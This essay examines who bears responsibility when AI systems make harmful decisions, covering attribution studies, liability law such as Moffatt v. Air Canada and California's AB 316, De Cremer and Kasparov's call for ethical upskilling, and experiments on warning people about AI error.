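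These results support the claim that an AI's bad behaviour results from human choices. Someone who turns a dial to "profit" has made a choice, even if they later deny it. But the results also show that a person can make that choice without stating it or even quite admitting it to themselves, so an investigator who looked only at the instruction would find nothing dishonest in it.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to judge stories about a driver with an AI assistant that warned of danger. When the assistant was working and the car crashed anyway, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale than when the assistant was off. They rated the AI 47 points more responsible, even though they also described it as a mere tool.

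In a follow-up, the researchers removed the AI label from the warning device. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points when the device was on, though the researchers did not count this as a reliable effect. The device's own rating did not rise. So the clearest effect of calling something "AI" was that people gave it some of the responsibility. But after a crash, they still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. When the driver avoided a crash, they gave the two about equal credit.

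People are thus somewhat inclined to accept "the algorithm did it", and Lima and colleagues suspect that explanations could make this worse. If a system appears to give reasons for its decisions, they argue, people may see it as deserving blame and lose sight of the company that made it. They did not test this directly. If they are right, the more interpretable technology that De Cremer and Kasparov ask for could encourage people to blame the algorithm, which is the habit the two want to stop.

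### A thousand loan officers

An invented example shows what happens to responsibility when an AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A bank employs a thousand loan officers, who each decide 20 applications a day and get 1% of them wrong. It replaces them with an AI that gets 0.1% wrong, supervised by one manager who works an eight-hour day.

| | Loan officers | AI and one manager |
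|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions a day | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions a day per responsible person | 0.2 | 20 |
| Time available per decision | 24 minutes | about 1.4 seconds |

The applicants are better off, since the bank treats a tenth as many of them wrongly. But the manager is responsible for a hundred times as many errors as each officer was, and cannot check every decision. If the manager spent 24 minutes on each case, as an officer did, they could check only 20 of the 20,000 a day. A random sample of 20 a day would include a wrong decision about once every 50 working days.

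Total harm has fallen, so in one sense there is less to be responsible for, but one person's share of it has grown and the kind of duty has changed. It would be unfair to blame the manager for missing a particular bad refusal, but the manager knows there will be about 20 every day. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge as useless for assigning responsibility, because it guarantees nothing about a particular case. Yet it is enough to create a duty to find out who the 20 are and give them a way to appeal. If they all recently changed their names, the bank has one fault to correct, which nobody would have noticed by looking at a single application.

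The 2021 paper leaves "more responsibility" open to more than one reading. This example supports the reading that responsibility grows, at least for whoever is left in charge. It only partly supports the call for more skill. The manager needs to understand error rates and sampling as well as ethics, and needs the authority to switch the system off. The example also leaves out the AI's developer.

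### How the law treats the excuse

Courts and legislatures have mostly rejected the defence that an algorithm was responsible, on several grounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling rested on ordinary negligence, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

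California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so a defendant in the position of Matthias's lift manufacturer would keep their best argument.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further because it does not require fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and the rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. They apply to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data,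 but not to purely financial loss or discrimination, so the bank's rejected applicants would have to rely on other laws.

A proposed US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a rule, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that nobody intended what the AI did. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

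## Who has taken up the call for ethics training, and does it work?

Liability law settles who pays after an AI has done harm. De Cremer and Kasparov hoped to prevent some of that harm by training people better. Their discussion of training takes up about a page, and De Cremer has since developed the idea into a fuller proposal that he calls ethical upskilling.

### From one page to a proposal

In September 2021, three months after their first paper, De Cremer and Kasparov published a second in the same journal, *The ethics of technology innovation*, subtitled "a double-edged sword?". De Cremer then wrote *Machines are not moral role models* (2022) alone, for *Nature Human Behaviour*. In their 2023 paper on AI tools and ethics, De Cremer and Narayanan cite *The ethics of technology innovation* for the claim that AI cannot act with intent, and *Machines are not moral role models* for the claim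 that moral choices depend on culture and situation. In another 2023 paper, *On educating ethics in the AI era*, they urge business schools to move "beyond digital upskilling, towards ethical upskilling".

The call for ethics training has also been used to advertise executive education. Northwest Education's *Moral Upskilling Should Take Precedence Over Digital Upskilling* summarises De Cremer's case and recommends a management programme at the National University of Singapore, where he ran his AI centre. The title puts ethics training ahead of digital training, whereas De Cremer and Kasparov's 2021 paper asked for it in addition to digital training.

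The 2021 paper's influence is harder to trace than it should be, even in De Cremer's own work. De Cremer and Narayanan reuse its image of the mirror and its ban on the phrase "the algorithm did it". They also repeat, almost word for word, a sentence about becoming better skilled at understanding our own behaviour. But they do not include the paper in their reference list. Where they credit De Cremer and Kasparov, they mostly cite the pair's March 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article on teamwork between people and machines.

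They cite that article for three points. The first two are that ethical concerns become more urgent as organisations depend more on AI, and that business leaders now think they can delegate ethics to machines. Both are in the June paper but not the March article, so this looks like a mix-up between two works by the same authors from the same year. The third is about "moral disengagement", which here means that people who rely on a machine feel less responsible for the results. Neither work uses the term, though the June paper has a similar idea in its warning against passing responsibility to algorithms.

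Kasparov has put more emphasis on people who mean to do harm. He told Khiri (2021), in the AFP interview *Chess legend Garry Kasparov warns humans a greater threat than AI*, that he worried more about what "dictatorial, totalitarian countries and the terrorists" might do with the technology. Ethics training won't solve that problem, because a secret police force that uses face recognition to find dissidents already knows what it is doing. The training is for people who mean well and still behave badly, the group De Cremer has studied for most of his career.

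### What ethical upskilling would involve

De Cremer and Narayanan start from "bounded ethicality", behavioural ethicists' term for the mental limits that make people act worse than they intend to. Many of these biases are unconscious, so they accept that pointing out people's errors is often not enough. They think training should also explain how the errors come about, give people ways to manage them, and measure whether people improve.

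De Cremer and Narayanan want AI to help with ethics training, and their main example is hiring. A company that trains a system on its past hiring decisions would normally use it to recommend new applicants. They would have managers study the system's output as a record of how the company used to hire. If it marks down women or members of a religious minority, the managers can ask what went wrong in the earlier decisions.

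They think AI is useful for this purpose because a system trained on thousands of decisions can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a few. They also think managers can use it to test counterfactuals, such as the same applicant with a different race, and so estimate how a decision would affect different groups before committing to it.

The last advantage is interpretability. A manager who is asked why they rejected someone may not know, whereas researchers have techniques for finding out which variables drive a model's output. They might find, for example, that a credit-scoring system designed to ignore race relies on postcodes, which can stand in for race. De Cremer and Narayanan admit that these techniques have serious limits. Larger models are harder to interpret, an explanation may be a misleading simplification, and two people may interpret the same explanation differently.

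In the hiring example, a model of past decisions shows whom the company preferred, but not which preferences were unfair. If it marks down applicants who have a gap in their employment, someone still has to judge whether that is a sensible precaution or a penalty for having raised children. The company may not want to find out, since a rejected applicant might be able to use the finding in court.

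De Cremer and Narayanan also propose changing the usual "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which the AI recommends a decision and a person approves or rejects it. They prefer "AI-in-the-loop", in which the person makes the decision and the AI only provides information about possible biases and moral flaws. For instance, a manager might draw up a shortlist and then learn from the AI that the list leaves out every qualified applicant over 50.

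This is a rule about procedure, so a company could adopt it without training anybody. But it would be expensive, because the imaginary bank that replaced a thousand loan officers with an AI and one manager would have to rehire most of the officers. De Cremer and Narayanan say that organisations will need more guidance on putting all this into practice, and they call for research on teaching and workflows. They do not report a trial of either ethical upskilling or AI-in-the-loop.

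### The lesson from freestyle chess

De Cremer and Kasparov's (2021) *Harvard Business Review* article, *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It*, also argues for procedure, using an example from chess. It describes a match Kasparov played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier, but in León, where both men had a computer to help them, they drew 3–3. The computers did the calculating, which removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage.

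De Cremer and Kasparov also cite the 2005 "freestyle" tournament that the two amateurs won. The event, on the website Playchess.com, allowed any combination of people and computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong computer and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is not much evidence for a general rule, especially when the story is about whoever happened to win. Office work also differs from chess in relevant ways. The amateurs had three computers and could compare their suggestions, while a recruiter usually has a single recommendation to accept or reject. The amateurs also found out after every game whether their process had worked, but a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

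If the rule holds outside chess, it poses a problem for the call to train people. The amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters but won because of how they worked with their machines. By analogy, a company that wants fairer decisions should look at how its staff and its AI work together before it looks at how much ethics the staff know. Defenders of training can answer that working well with computers is itself a skill that somebody has to teach.

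In the article, De Cremer and Kasparov do recommend training for team leaders, but the danger they expected was that staff would distrust the machine as an outsider, share less information with it and avoid working with it. They were also less concerned about responsibility than they would be three months later. They wrote that AI suits routine work with clear rules, citing Amazon's use of algorithms to supervise workers "and even fire them", but did not discuss who is responsible when an algorithm fires the wrong person.

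### Do warnings help people overrule a bad AI?

More recent evidence concerns people who trust a machine too much. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested a short on-screen message, a far smaller intervention than an ethics course, in the three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

Participants played clinicians who had to diagnose an invented disease. They looked at tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and the majority colour showed whether the patient had the disease. For the first 60 samples, an AI suggested an answer. Its suggestion was wrong for the ten samples with one particular 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

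The first experiment had 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The other two recruited 198 and 243 people online, and used a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group who worked without the AI throughout. The table gives the error rates on the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

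| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Warnings worked most clearly in the second experiment. In the first, the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The gap between the error-rate and accuracy wordings was not statistically reliable, so the evidence only weakly supports Vicente and Matute's advice to publish an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy.

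The warning that had worked in the second experiment had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute think it helped afterwards, because the warned group's errors no longer differed reliably from those of people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group's still did. This evidence is indirect, and a direct comparison of the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) found no reliable difference.

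What interests me least about these numbers is whether people knew the AI was fallible, because most of them did.

In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned people who used the AI said they had noticed errors. On average they put its error rate at 19%, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they got about a third of the affected samples wrong. In the first experiment, the group given no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but also made the most errors. Such people would do well in a quiz at the end of a training course, so a quiz would be a poor test of whether the course had changed what they do.

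The warnings also failed to stop the bias from spreading to new cases. After the AI was turned off, participants saw some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. In the first two experiments, warned participants were about as likely as unwarned ones to classify these the way the AI would have. This is a bad sign for ethics training, which has to prepare people for cases it didn't cover.

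The third experiment also gives a rough idea of how well people catch an AI's mistakes. The AI alone was wrong about 10 of the 60 samples. Adding up the error rates for every type of sample, people who worked with the AI made about four errors each, whether or not they had read the warning, while people who worked alone made about two. Those working with the AI therefore caught roughly two-thirds of its mistakes, but they would have done better without it. In Kasparov's terms, this was a good player with a machine and a bad process. On a harder task, where people make more mistakes themselves, the AI might have helped.

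AI-in-the-loop might be a better process. Vicente and Matute's participants saw the AI's answer at the same time as the sample. If they had committed to an answer first, they might have done as well as the people who worked alone, but none of the three experiments tested this.

Vicente and Matute review earlier studies that found problems with the alternatives. In a study by Vered and colleagues, people who had read about an AI's limitations still followed its bad advice. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and AI, which counts against De Cremer and Narayanan's hopes for interpretability. Warnings can also backfire. Gaba and colleagues found that people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

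None of this tests ethics training directly. A volunteer who miscounts coloured cells harms nobody, and a course lasting several days might work even if two sentences on a screen don't. A direct test would assign managers at random to take the course or not, and compare the two groups' decisions months later. De Cremer and Narayanan themselves demand that training measure people's progress, which seems to require a test of this kind.

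### What a course leaves unchanged

The main objection to ethics training is that people often make bad decisions because of their working conditions, which training does not change. Vicente and Matute note that companies often introduce AI so that fewer people can make more decisions in less time. They add that employees may follow advice they think is wrong because they will be blamed if they overrule the AI and turn out to be mistaken.

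A recruiter with 300 applications to deal with by Friday might suspect, after taking an ethics course, that her software is unfair to older applicants. If she accepts its ranking and the new employee is a disappointment, she can point to the software, whereas a bad hire after she overrules it is her mistake. She may not even have permission to change the ranking. The course has made her more aware of the problem but hasn't given her more time or authority to deal with it.

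De Cremer and Kasparov say that technology companies care most about speed and will not let ethics disrupt the market on which they have built their reputations. An engineer at such a company could finish an ethics course and still face the same launch date. Kasparov may prefer education partly because he has doubts about regulation. He told Verdict that too much of it could inhibit innovation and leave a country behind in AI.

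De Cremer can fairly reply that he has always thought incentives matter. In *The road to a human-centred digital society*, De Cremer, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) compare the state of the technology industry with the 2008 financial crisis and warn that, without a change of course, intelligent technologies will mainly serve the people who develop and own them. Since this complaint is about power and money, it would be odd to read De Cremer's call for training as a claim that training is enough.

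He could add that somebody chose the recruiter's deadline. De Cremer and Narayanan want to train leaders as well as ordinary staff, and a leader can extend a deadline or let a recruiter overrule the software. So training the recruiter's boss might do more good than training the recruiter. This reply works only if leaders who take the course then make such changes, even when doing so costs the company money.

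Legal rules also depend on people who know how to apply them. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them and override their output. But Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define the skills an overseer needs. Ethical upskilling could help fill that gap if people who take the course reject more of an AI's bad recommendations than people who don't.
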